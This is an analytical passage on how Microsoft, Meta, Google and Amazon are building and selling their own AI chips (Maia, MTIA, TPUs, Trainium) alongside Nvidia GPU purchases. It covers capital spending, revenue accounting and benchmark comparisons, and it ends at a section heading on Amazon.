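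Meta's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Bloomberg reported the plan, while CoreWeave's fell 10.8% and Nebius's 12.4%. Meta is a large customer of both neoclouds, so they could lose its business and have to compete with it. Meta (2025) said it would meet its growing needs both by building and by contracting with cloud providers. Those contracts last for years, and a company that commits to capacity in advance can easily end up with more than it needs at a particular time, which may be why Meta has spare capacity while it rents from others.

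### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. It was meant to run Copilot and Azure's service for OpenAI models, and to do some training, according to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*. The Information reported in June 2025 that mass production of the second generation had slipped by at least six months, into 2026.

Microsoft designed Maia 200 for inference. Its 272 megabytes of fast on-chip memory keep some of a model's weights close to the circuits that use them. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, AI models were running on the chip within days of the first packaged parts arriving, and the first racks reached a data center in less than half the time that comparable programs take. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Microsoft had installed the chip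 in the United States, Europe and Australia. It runs OpenAI's models, Microsoft's MAI models and some open-source ones.

Microsoft says its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its fleet, which would make the same work about 23% cheaper. The company doesn't identify that hardware or explain which costs it counts.

On October 12, 2026, Microsoft announced Maia 300, which it plans to deploy from 2027 as the main hardware for running AI in its own products. Its computing parts use TSMC's 2-nanometer process, while parts that mostly move data use a cheaper 3-nanometer process, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026). Microsoft also simplified the network by using Ethernet both within and between groups of chips, whereas GPU systems typically use a different network for each. This helps when some chips process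 a user's prompt and others generate the answer, because intermediate results must move between them.

Microsoft's efficiency claims are hard to reconcile. It says that Maia 300 will do 40% more work per watt than leading GPU-based systems and more than twice as much as Maia 200. If both comparisons used the same task, Maia 200 would do less than 70% as much work per watt as the leading GPU systems. Yet Microsoft also says that Maia 200 delivers up to 1.7 times more output per watt than such systems on AI features in Teams and Copilot. The comparisons most likely use different GPUs or different tasks. Microsoft didn't name the GPU systems in the Maia 300 comparison, and practitioners have questioned the claim, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

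Maia 300's planned volume matters more for Nvidia than its exact efficiency. A Maia 300 rack holds 96 chips and uses about 167 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so a million chips would need about 1.7 gigawatts before cooling. The same power could run about 880,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, whose racks hold 72 GPUs and use 142 kilowatts. If Maia 300 really did 40% more work per watt than those racks, Microsoft would need over 1.2 million GB300s to match it. At just under $50,000 per GPU, Epoch AI's upper figure for recent racks with networking, the smaller number of GPUs would cost roughly $44 billion and the larger roughly $62 billion. Both exceed Microsoft's estimated purchases from Nvidia in the year to January 2026.

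Nvidia's future sales may not fall by that amount, though. Microsoft said "potentially" more than a million chips, and the program, which has already been delayed once, could be delayed again. By 2027 Microsoft would also be comparing Maia with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, instead of the GB300. And as long as Microsoft can't meet demand, it might run Copilot on Maia and rent the freed GPUs to customers, without canceling any orders.

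### Meta's MTIA

Meta's custom chip is the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Meta dropped an early inference chip after a small trial went badly, and in 2022 ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. It later succeeded with chips for ranking and recommendation models. These models look up stored information about users and posts in very large tables, so they need a different balance of memory and arithmetic from a language model. Meta runs them constantly, which makes them a good first use for a specialized chip.

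In March 2026 Meta set out plans for four generations, all due by the end of 2027, according to Daloopa's *NVIDIA Customer Concentration* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company:

| Chip | Status or plan in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Hundreds of thousands deployed, running recommendation models; also tested with Llama, Meta's language model |
| MTIA 400 | In laboratory testing before deployment in data centers |
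| MTIA 450 | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Planned for later in 2027 |

A new chip roughly every six months is very fast for custom hardware. Meta gets help from Broadcom, which also works on Google's TPUs. In April, Meta and Broadcom extended their partnership through 2029, with an initial commitment of more than one gigawatt of MTIA capacity.

Daloopa considers Meta the most aggressive of the big technology companies in replacing Nvidia. It reasons that because Meta uses its MTIA chips only internally, each gigawatt of them displaces Nvidia hardware that Meta would otherwise have bought. I'd put less weight on internal use than Daloopa does.

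Without MTIA, a cheaper chip, Meta might have bought AMD's GPUs for the same work or expanded more slowly. Recommendation models are only part of what Meta runs. Meta has tested MTIA with Llama, but that is far from training its next language model on it.

### AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs

AMD is the other large seller of GPUs, and Microsoft and Meta were its main early customers for AI. Epoch AI relies on estimates from 2024 that the two companies bought most of the Instinct data center GPUs AMD sold. It extends this pattern to 2025 with less confidence because there is much less research on AMD's customers than on Nvidia's.

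A buyer can switch to AMD without designing a chip, but it still has to adapt software written for Nvidia's CUDA. That is easier for a company with many engineers and a few large workloads than for one with many small programs. The option to buy from AMD also gives a large buyer more bargaining power with Nvidia.

Meta has committed to six gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs, with deliveries due to start in late 2026. Daloopa estimates the deal is worth $60 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Meta's initial commitment to its own chip, MTIA, is one gigawatt, so by committed capacity AMD is Meta's biggest alternative to Nvidia. Microsoft hasn't announced a comparable AMD purchase, but it said in July 2026 that it would be among the first cloud providers to deploy Helios, AMD's new rack-sized system, along with Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

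The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had also signed a multi-year deal, worth billions of dollars, to rent Google's TPUs for developing AI models. The companies had also discussed Meta buying TPUs for its own data centers from 2027. In the ownership figures, the rented TPUs would count as Google's and any purchased ones as Meta's.

### Why Google replaced more GPUs

Microsoft and Meta spent roughly 35% of their 2025 capital expenditure on Nvidia's products. If Google had done the same, it would have bought about $15 billion more from Nvidia than it did. This is a crude estimate of the purchases that TPUs replaced. Google spent an estimated $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips that year.

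Google started much earlier and develops its leading models and chips together. Microsoft's most important models came from OpenAI, which still ran most of its Azure work on Nvidia hardware in April 2026, according to Daloopa. To move those models to Maia, Microsoft had to make another company's software run well on a new chip. Meta controls its own models, but its first successful chips were for recommendation, just as its demand for language-model training was growing quickly. Both companies needed a lot of capacity in 2024 and 2025, and Nvidia had a product ready.

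Microsoft also has less freedom to choose its chips. Customers who rent Azure servers often bring software written for CUDA, and will go to another cloud if Azure offers only Maia. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has stressed the need for a "fungible" fleet that can serve many kinds of work, and said Microsoft would turn down business that is too concentrated, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. GPUs suit that strategy because Microsoft can move them from one customer to another.

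Many Azure customers pay per token to use a model instead of renting a server, so they have no reason to care which chip runs it. Microsoft's Maia 200 chip already runs some of OpenAI's models for Azure. As more customers buy AI this way, Microsoft can use its own chips for a larger part of its cloud business.

Meta can choose whatever chips run its software best, since it has had no cloud customers to satisfy. Even so, Meta and Microsoft spent about the same share of their capital expenditure on Nvidia products in 2025. The freedom to switch evidently makes little difference until a company can get a good enough alternative in large quantities. MTIA's newer generations and the AMD deal could give Meta that alternative in 2027. If Meta starts a cloud business, it will have a new reason to keep buying Nvidia's GPUs, because outside customers are most likely to want them.

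## Google: from making chips for itself to selling them

Google owns more AI computing capacity than any other company, most of it in its own TPUs. For about a decade it used these chips itself or rented them out through its cloud. In the second quarter of 2026 it began delivering them to customers who install them in their own data centers, and in October Oracle announced it would offer TPUs on its cloud, which competes with Google's. Morgan Stanley analysts expect Google to sell $84 billion of TPU systems in 2027. Google hasn't published a forecast, and its managers say its own AI models get chips first.

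### From an internal chip to the eighth generation

The TPU dates from 2015, when Google used it only in-house, according to a timeline by Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. The first generation could only run trained models. The second, which Google announced in 2017, could also train them. Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018.

The core of a TPU is a large grid of simple circuits that multiply and add. Each circuit passes its result straight to a neighbor, so numbers can cross the whole grid before the chip writes anything back to memory. This saves time and electricity on multiplication but does little for many other jobs a GPU can do.

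The current, eighth generation came out in April 2026 as two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The 8t has a module that retrieves training data from memory faster, while the 8i has one that, by Google's account, cuts the delay in one phase of inference by a factor of five (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google supplies both with networking technology that lets data bypass a server's ordinary processors. Two designs suit a company that can fill whole data centers with each, but a smaller buyer that trains models one month and serves them the next may prefer a single chip that does both well.

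Google shares the design work with Broadcom. Broadly, Google decides what the chip should do and how its parts fit together, and Broadcom turns this into a detailed layout that TSMC can manufacture. Google therefore avoids Nvidia's margin but pays Broadcom's. *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site ServerNews, links to the site's earlier reports that Google brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, because of Broadcom's fees, and that it also agreed to develop AI chips with the American company Marvell. According to another of these reports, Google ordered packaging for three million TPUs from Intel because TSMC couldn't keep up with demand. A shortage of packaging limits the number of finished chips even when there is enough silicon.

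### Google's fleet, and why it still buys GPUs

According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. TPUs provided about three quarters of Google's compute, while every other hyperscaler relied mainly on Nvidia.

Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents most accurate for training, which is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic. But Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026 that Google was using both TPUs and GPUs mainly to serve its models. If so, much of Google's fleet does work that H100-equivalents measure less accurately.

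The remaining quarter of the fleet is over a million H100-equivalents, mostly Nvidia GPUs. Google spent an estimated $17 billion with Nvidia in the year to January 2026, even though it had a mature chip of its own. It probably did so mainly because, like Microsoft, it has many cloud customers whose software depends on CUDA. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Google's managers described Nvidia's GPUs as a core part of what the company offers. GPUs also add capacity when Google can't get enough TPUs.

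Google also rents capacity from others. On Alphabet's July earnings call, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that Google would use more third-party capacity in the third quarter as a "bridging strategy" while it built more of its own, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. A summary of the call in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) names SpaceX as one supplier. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter that ended in June lists a short-term lease with an unnamed party that commits the company to about $5.8 billion and was due to start in the third quarter. This lease may be the SpaceX deal. SpaceX's large AI data centers came from xAI, which built them with Nvidia GPUs, so Google probably uses more Nvidia hardware than it buys.

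### What Google sells, and how it records the revenue

In April 2026, Pichai said that Google would consider selling TPUs to AI laboratories, capital markets firms and high-performance computing users. Three months later, Ashkenazi disclosed that Google had made its first deliveries to customers' data centers in the second quarter (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Ashkenazi didn't name the customers. Anthropic is one, and The Information reported in October that OpenAI planned to become another.

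Google sells a complete system. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said it includes the hardware, system software, compilers (programs that translate a customer's code into instructions for the chip) and optical networking (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The package also includes installation, support and an extended warranty. Alphabet says the contracts are limited in number and meant for specialized, very large-scale work, for customers that need the equipment on their own premises or can provide the site.

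Prices and contract lengths aren't public, but the accounting rules in Alphabet's filing show some of the terms. Alphabet records revenue from hardware and software when the customer takes control of them, and spreads revenue from support and the warranty over the period they cover. Some customers have options that Alphabet treats as rights of return, so it subtracts expected returns from revenue. An accelerator loses value quickly when better ones come out, and a customer who can return it leaves some of that risk with Google.

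Suppose a customer signs a $100 million contract, with $90 million for hardware and software and $10 million for five years of support. Google would record $92 million in the first year and $2 million in each of the next four. If the customer instead rented the same equipment for $20 million a year, Google would record that amount each year. A few large deliveries can therefore make a quarter's growth look much stronger, and growth will look weaker a year later unless Google delivers even more.

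Selling TPUs also changes how Google accounts for their cost. Google records the TPUs it rents out as capital expenditure and depreciates them over time, while those it plans to sell count as inventory until the customer takes them. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion in June 2026. That figure also includes Pixel phones and other devices, but most of the increase is presumably TPU hardware awaiting delivery.

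### The effect on cloud revenue

Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. The company called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to that growth but gave no figure. Kurian said that Google Cloud Platform, the main rental business, provided the vast majority of revenue and that growth was very strong even without TPU sales.

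Cloud's growth in earlier quarters gives a rough estimate of third-quarter revenue from TPU systems. Cloud revenue grew 63% in the first quarter of 2026 and 82% in the second, when TPU sales had barely begun. If the rest of the business had again grown 82% in the third quarter, it would have brought in about $27.6 billion, leaving around $3 billion for TPU systems. But growth was already accelerating before TPU sales started. If the rest of the business grew 95%, TPU systems brought in only about $1 billion.

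Most of the growth came from renting capacity and selling software. TPU sales should have a larger effect in 2027, when Alphabet expects to record the vast majority of the revenue from its existing sales agreements.

Google's managers warned in July that TPU sales would put pressure on the cloud business's margin in the short term. Google Cloud's operating margin was about 36% in both the second and third quarters, but it could still fall as TPU systems make up a larger share of revenue.

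### Oracle and Blackstone

On October 27, 2026, Oracle said it would offer Google's TPU 8t and 8i on its cloud from 2027. Smaller providers such as Fluidstack had already run TPUs in their data centers, but no major cloud other than Google's had offered them. Parekh notes that The Information reported that Oracle is buying the chips, and that the users will be large customers Oracle shares with Google. Google would then be supplying equipment to a rival cloud company.

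Five months earlier, in May, the investment firm Blackstone had announced a joint venture with Google to create another cloud company based on TPUs. Blackstone will initially invest $5 billion of equity, and the venture plans to bring 500 megawatts of capacity online in 2027. It will rent out TPUs with data center space, networking and operations, as an alternative to Google's cloud, according to StorageNewsletter's *Blackstone Announces Joint Venture with Google to Create New TPU Cloud* (2026). Blackstone will own the majority, and the deal is worth about $25 billion including debt, according to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud*. Lenders would therefore provide up to four times as much as Blackstone.

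Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's October filing lists a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture of which Google owns less than half. Crux AI is very likely the Blackstone venture. The ownership matches, and a contract worth two thirds of the $25 billion is plausible because computing equipment makes up most of the cost of an AI data center.

There are now four ways to get TPUs:

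| Route | Likely owner of the TPUs | What Google receives |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Google | Rental fees as customers use the chips or over the contract |
| Direct sale | The customer | Payment for the hardware and software, recorded at handover, plus support fees |
| Oracle's cloud, from 2027 | Oracle | Probably the same as for a direct sale |
| Blackstone venture | The venture | Payment under a supply contract, plus a minority share of any profits |

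These routes will make TPU ownership harder to estimate. Epoch AI assigned every TPU made through 2025 to Google, but it has to split those made from 2026 on among Google and several buyers, who may not publish how many they have.

The venture also lets Google expand the use of TPUs without paying for all the data centers itself. Blackstone and the lenders put up most of the money, and Google gets paid for the equipment. But if the venture fails, Google would still lose money on its shares and miss out on future orders.

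### Capital expenditure and purchase commitments

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, or 121% of the cash its operations brought in (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It covered the gap by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. In June it had already raised $49.6 billion from common and preferred stock, partly to pay for AI infrastructure.

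Alphabet forecasts capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last quarter. It expects a significant increase in 2027. Accelerators account for only part of this spending. About 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure by value is servers and networking equipment, and the rest is mainly land and buildings.

Its promises to suppliers are much larger:

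| Obligation | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $811.0 billion | $924.4 billion |
| Leases that haven't started yet | $85.2 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment | $51.4 billion | $98.5 billion |

The purchase commitments are more than four times the capital expenditure planned for 2026. Most are for technical infrastructure and inventory, under supply agreements that run mainly through 2030. The rest includes energy and content licenses. Alphabet doesn't publish how much is for TPUs. Because the commitments cover inventory, some of the money will pay for systems Google intends to sell. If customers buy fewer than planned, Google may still have to pay for the parts.

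Under the guarantees, Alphabet promises to cover certain payments if a data center tenant fails to make them, which can let the developer borrow more cheaply. If the tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the building or sublet it. The guarantees can last up to 15 years, far longer than an accelerator stays competitive. The filing doesn't list the tenants, but some of the buildings presumably house TPUs, in which case Google is using its credit to help customers find room for its chips.

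### How many TPUs Google keeps

Ghoshal reported in July that Google still keeps most of its TPUs, either to use itself or to rent out. Google doesn't publish how many it makes or sells, but outside forecasts give a rough idea.

The brokerage GF Securities expects total TPU shipments to rise from 2.85 million in 2025 to 4.5 million in 2026 and 8.84 million in 2027, according to *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026). Duprey points out that this is one analyst's model and that Google hasn't committed to those numbers. Nearly half of the 2027 total depends on growth in that year, so a delay in a new chip or a shortage of packaging could leave shipments well below the forecast.

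Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, estimates only the TPU systems that Google sells. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that he expects these sales to reach 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028, up from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026. They would bring in $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. By comparison, Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the October 2026 quarter alone. Parekh cites another analyst's estimate of $138 billion for TPU sales in 2028, more than a quarter above Nowak's.

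If the $16.8 billion Crux AI contract covers only the venture's first 500 megawatts, Google will receive about $34 billion per gigawatt, which would suggest that Nowak's price is too low. Perhaps more likely, the contract also includes extra services or later phases.

To compare the two forecasts for 2027, we need to know how much power each TPU uses. Microsoft's Maia 300 racks use about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, and Nvidia's GB300 racks use about 2 kilowatts per GPU. If TPU systems use between 1 and 2 kilowatts per chip, 3.2 gigawatts would be 1.6 to 3.2 million TPUs, or roughly 20% to 35% of GF's total. Google would then keep at least 65%, minus any TPUs that customers get through Broadcom, which Nowak may not count. The number sold that way could be large, because Anthropic gets TPU systems through Broadcom as well as from Google. Epoch AI expected Anthropic alone to own 10% to 20% of the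 TPUs made in 2026, far more than Nowak's 0.3 gigawatts would amount to.

Google will probably keep more than half of its TPUs in 2027, but a much smaller share than in 2025. If total shipments nearly double, it could sell a third of them and still add more TPUs to its own fleet than it did in 2026.

### Selling a scarce chip to competitors

Google is short of computing capacity and rents some from other companies at high cost, yet it is now selling TPUs. Whether this makes sense depends on whether it lacks chips or places to run them. A sold TPU goes into a building that someone else has found, powered and paid for, so if Google lacks buildings and electricity, it gives up little by selling chips it has nowhere to install. Ashkenazi described outside capacity as a bridge while Google builds more of its own, which suggests that a lack of sites is at least part of the problem. But if Google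 is short of chips, as the reported Intel order suggests, every TPU it sells is one that its own models and cloud customers can't use.

Pichai says Google first sets aside what it needs to develop frontier models, then balances the needs of its other products against outside demand. He said in July that sales would grow with demand, as far as those needs and supply constraints allowed. This order of priority is sensible, but outsiders can't easily check whether Google follows it because the company doesn't publish the allocation.

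Cash is another reason to sell. When Google rents out a TPU, it pays for the chip first and recovers the money over several years. When it sells one, it receives most of the money around delivery, which is more attractive when free cash flow is negative. Sales also spread the cost of designing each generation over more chips, and the larger orders help Google negotiate for memory and manufacturing capacity. As more engineers learn to write software for TPUs, CUDA also gives Nvidia less protection from competitors.

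Some of the customers compete directly with Google. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that rival Gemini, and Oracle sells cloud services. If Google refused to supply them in normal times, they would buy from Nvidia instead, and Google would lose the sale without weakening its competitors. But in a shortage, they can't replace every TPU with a GPU, so Google's sales do increase what they can train and serve. Google is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it loses less by helping that rival.

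The profit on each sale may be modest. Nowak assumes a gross margin of 30%, compared with about 75% for Nvidia. At 30%, $84 billion in sales would leave about $25 billion before research and other operating costs. Google might earn more by renting out the same chips, especially while demand exceeds supply, but it would have to provide the buildings and power and accept the risk that rental prices fall.

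Google presents the sales as an extension of its cloud business. Kurian says Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers, who start by renting. He also says that putting systems in other companies' data centers lets Google reach more of the market. At an investor conference in September, he said Google offered prices 2.7 times better for training and 80% better for inference, according to ServerNews. The article doesn't give the basis for comparison. In October he compared the new TPUs with earlier generations, so these figures may be of little use for comparing a TPU with a current Nvidia GPU.

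Alphabet's shares fell nearly 12% on October 29, the day after it announced the record cloud growth, Haranas reported. Parekh attributes the fall mainly to capital expenditure and negative free cash flow. Investors were reacting to Alphabet's total spending, which would be high even if it sold no TPUs.

Alphabet warns that supplying TPU systems may raise its costs and make its operations more complex. If customers or partners fail to meet their obligations, it may not get paid and may have excess capacity that it can't easily redeploy. But unlike Nvidia, which has to find another buyer for a GPU that a customer no longer wants, Google can use a returned or unsold TPU for its own models, as long as it has a building and enough power to run it.

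## Amazon: buying Nvidia's chips and its own at the same time

Amazon designs its own accelerator, Trainium, and is also one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by April 2026, according to Daloopa. In August, AWS said it would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. Amazon plans to start supplying Trainium to other companies' data centers in late 2027.

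### Capital expenditure and GPU orders

Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, more than any other hyperscaler. That is up from $128 billion in 2025 and from the $200 billion it planned in February. Chief executive Andy Jassy attributed the $20 billion increase since February mainly to the higher cost of memory chips, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of that increase therefore probably won't buy extra computing capacity. The $220 billion also covers warehouses, robots and satellites. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of negative $42.4 billion for the year to September, and Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

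Epoch AI's estimated shares imply that Amazon spent about $9 billion with Nvidia in the year to January 2025 and about $17 billion in the following year, when it was also installing Trainium2 in large numbers. Epoch AI is less sure about Amazon's share than about Microsoft's or Meta's, but mostly rules out a share of 5% or less in 2025. Even 5% would have meant spending almost $10 billion, so Amazon's spending on GPUs very likely didn't fall.

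The orders since then are much larger. In March 2026 Nvidia and AWS announced a deal for 1 million GPUs. An Nvidia executive told Reuters the deal would run through 2027, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Signs Deal With Amazon to Sell 1 Million by 2027 End*. The August agreement adds another 2 million GPUs. AWS said demand had exceeded its expectations, according to Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order*. The expanded deal also includes Nvidia's Vera CPUs and systems with 100,000 GPUs for the US government.

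Neither company has published a price. At $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU, roughly the range for Blackwell chips and complete racks, 2 million GPUs would cost $60 billion to $100 billion, or $30 billion to $50 billion a year. The annual cost would be two to three times what Amazon spent with Nvidia in the year to January 2026, and 14% to 23% of Amazon's 2026 capital expenditure, compared with about 13% in 2025. Since Amazon's total spending will rise again in 2027, Nvidia's share of it may not change much.

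If the new GPUs are only as fast as recent Blackwell models, 2 million of them will provide about 5 million H100-equivalents. Google's entire fleet was about that size at the end of 2025.

### Trainium's generations

Annapurna Labs, a chip design company that Amazon bought in 2015, designs Trainium, and TSMC manufactures it. Amazon (2026) announced that Wiwynn, a Taiwanese server maker that builds custom data center hardware for Amazon, is expanding a factory in Texas to make more of it. Amazon announced its first AI chip, Inferentia, in 2018. Inferentia only ran models that had already been trained, and Trainium followed in 2020 as a chip for training. The names are now misleading, because Amazon uses the newer Trainium chips heavily for inference.

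In his 2026 letter to shareholders, published that spring, Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that Trainium3, which began shipping at the start of 2026, was nearly fully subscribed. Trainium4 was about 18 months from broad availability, which would be late 2027, but customers had already reserved much of it.

In December 2026 Amazon also announced Trainium3SR, which relies on very fast on-chip memory to generate answers with little delay (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). Nine months earlier, AWS had agreed to install Cerebras chips alongside Trainium to do the same job. Amazon may therefore soon compete with a second chip supplier while buying from it.

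Amazon hasn't published a recent count of Trainium chips. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year at that pace, presumably including GPUs. If AWS spreads the million GPUs from the March deal evenly over 2026 and 2027, about 500,000 of the 2.25 million are GPUs and most of the rest are Trainium. Trainium would then make up over three quarters of the new chips but less than two thirds of the new H100-equivalents, because Trainium3's peak 8-bit speed is only about 1.3 times an H100's, compared with 2.5 times for a recent Blackwell GPU.

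### What Amazon earns from its chips

Amazon reports its chip revenue as an annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The run rate passed $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $25 billion in the second (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). The $20 billion figure covers Trainium, the Graviton CPU and Nitro networking chips. An earlier figure of over $10 billion left out Nitro, so some of the apparent growth comes from adding it.

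Trainium's own revenue was probably well below $20 billion. Jassy put the run rate of AWS's entire AI business at just over $15 billion in the first quarter. That figure includes the rental of Nvidia GPUs, but it's still less than the figure for Amazon's chips. So a large part of the chip revenue must have come from Graviton and Nitro, which mostly do ordinary cloud work.

These figures also aren't comparable with Nvidia's sales, because Amazon rents its chips out instead of selling them. Jassy estimated that if the chip business were a separate company selling this year's chips to AWS and others, its run rate would be about $50 billion.

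### Testing the price advantage

Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 improved on Trainium2 by another 30% to 40%. He didn't name the GPUs or the tasks. He also expects Trainium to eventually save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital expenditure.

The best outside evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that added Trainium3 to its AgentX benchmark in November 2026. AgentX replays real sessions of AI coding agents and measures how much work a system does at different response speeds. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first dataset came from 393 sessions, in which the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Much of the chips' work is therefore processing long prompts.

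EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results for GLM, a large open model:

| | Trainium3 | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost per chip-hour | $1.05 | $2.31 |
| Performance per dollar, at Trainium3's best | up to 2.28 | 1 |
| Time to first token at peak performance (90th percentile) | 4.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

A GB300 costs 2.2 times as much per hour as a Trainium3, so Trainium3's 2.28-fold advantage per dollar means that each chip did only about 4% more work than a GB300. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the lower cost. Still, it's impressive that a chip with about half the GB300's peak 8-bit speed did as much work. H100-equivalents would badly understate Trainium3's value for this kind of work.

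The test measures the cost to the chip's owner, which for a GB300 includes Nvidia's margin. The result therefore supports Jassy's claim that Trainium saves Amazon money. How much a customer saves by renting Trainium depends on what Amazon charges.

Amazon submitted the results itself, and Faisal notes that they are a preview. In *AWS Challenger*, SemiAnalysis's own account, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) thank Trainium's designers for helping to validate the firm's more detailed hardware tests. *AWS Challenger* reports that Trainium3 beat every accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin on performance per dollar at all response speeds. The exception matters because the GPUs that AWS will install in 2027 and 2028 will probably be Vera Rubin or newer.

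There is less evidence on training. SemiAnalysis spent a couple of weeks with Trainium3 racks, and *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes a good experience with some bugs but calls the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". Training is harder to support than inference because researchers keep changing their models' designs, and each change may need functions that the chip's software lacks.

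### A few large customers

Only a few very large customers used Trainium at scale in October 2025, and Amazon was counting on Trainium3 to reach more, according to VectorShift's summary of Amazon's earnings call. Project Rainier, a cluster for Anthropic, had over 500,000 Trainium2 chips, more than a third of the 1.4 million that Amazon had deployed by April 2026.

Future demand looks at least as concentrated. By Amazon's first-quarter results, customers had committed to spend over $225 billion on Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to spend $100 billion or more with AWS. Not all of that is for Trainium, but the two companies probably account for most of the $225 billion. By the third quarter, commitments for Trainium and Graviton together were more than 20 times as high as a year earlier, according to the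 Chinese business news report *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). An increase that large probably reflects a few very large contracts.

Many ordinary customers use Trainium without choosing it. Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from many developers, runs most of its inference on Trainium. Customers pay for a model's output, so Amazon can pick the chip. The number of tokens Bedrock handles grew nearly 17-fold in the year to September 2026. But some of this demand also depends on Anthropic, because Claude is one of the models Bedrock offers.

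Customers who rent Trainium directly and run their own code on it are probably a much smaller group. Until recently, they had to rewrite that code. Most AI developers use PyTorch, a programming framework, and in October 2026 Amazon released TorchNeuron, software that lets PyTorch programs run on Trainium after changing one setting. *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026), an article on Amazon's site, lists the voice AI company Cartesia and the Lieber Institute, a brain research center, among the early users. In Amazon's demonstration, a model learned at the same rate per step on Trainium as on a conventional chip. This suggests the software calculates correctly, but doesn't show its speed or cost.

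### Selling Trainium to other data centers

In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and AI model work, said the company was in talks to sell Trainium for use in other companies' data centers. He cited growing demand outside the United States for computing capacity under local control, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). In July Jassy said there was a "real chance" of such sales, and in October he said Amazon intended to begin them late in 2027.

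Bloomberg reported on November 29 that Amazon was already testing Trainium in data centers it didn't build, to check that the chips work with other makers' networking equipment. *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell complete systems before individual chips because most large buyers want equipment that works when it arrives. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reported that Jassy described the plan as a multibillion-dollar business. Amazon hasn't announced prices, customers or an exact date.

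Google is more than a year ahead of Amazon with its TPUs. Amazon's chip sales will also depend on how much manufacturing capacity it can get from TSMC (Radar Digital, *Amazon prepares sale of Trainium chips to rival Nvidia*, 2026).

### Why Amazon keeps buying GPUs

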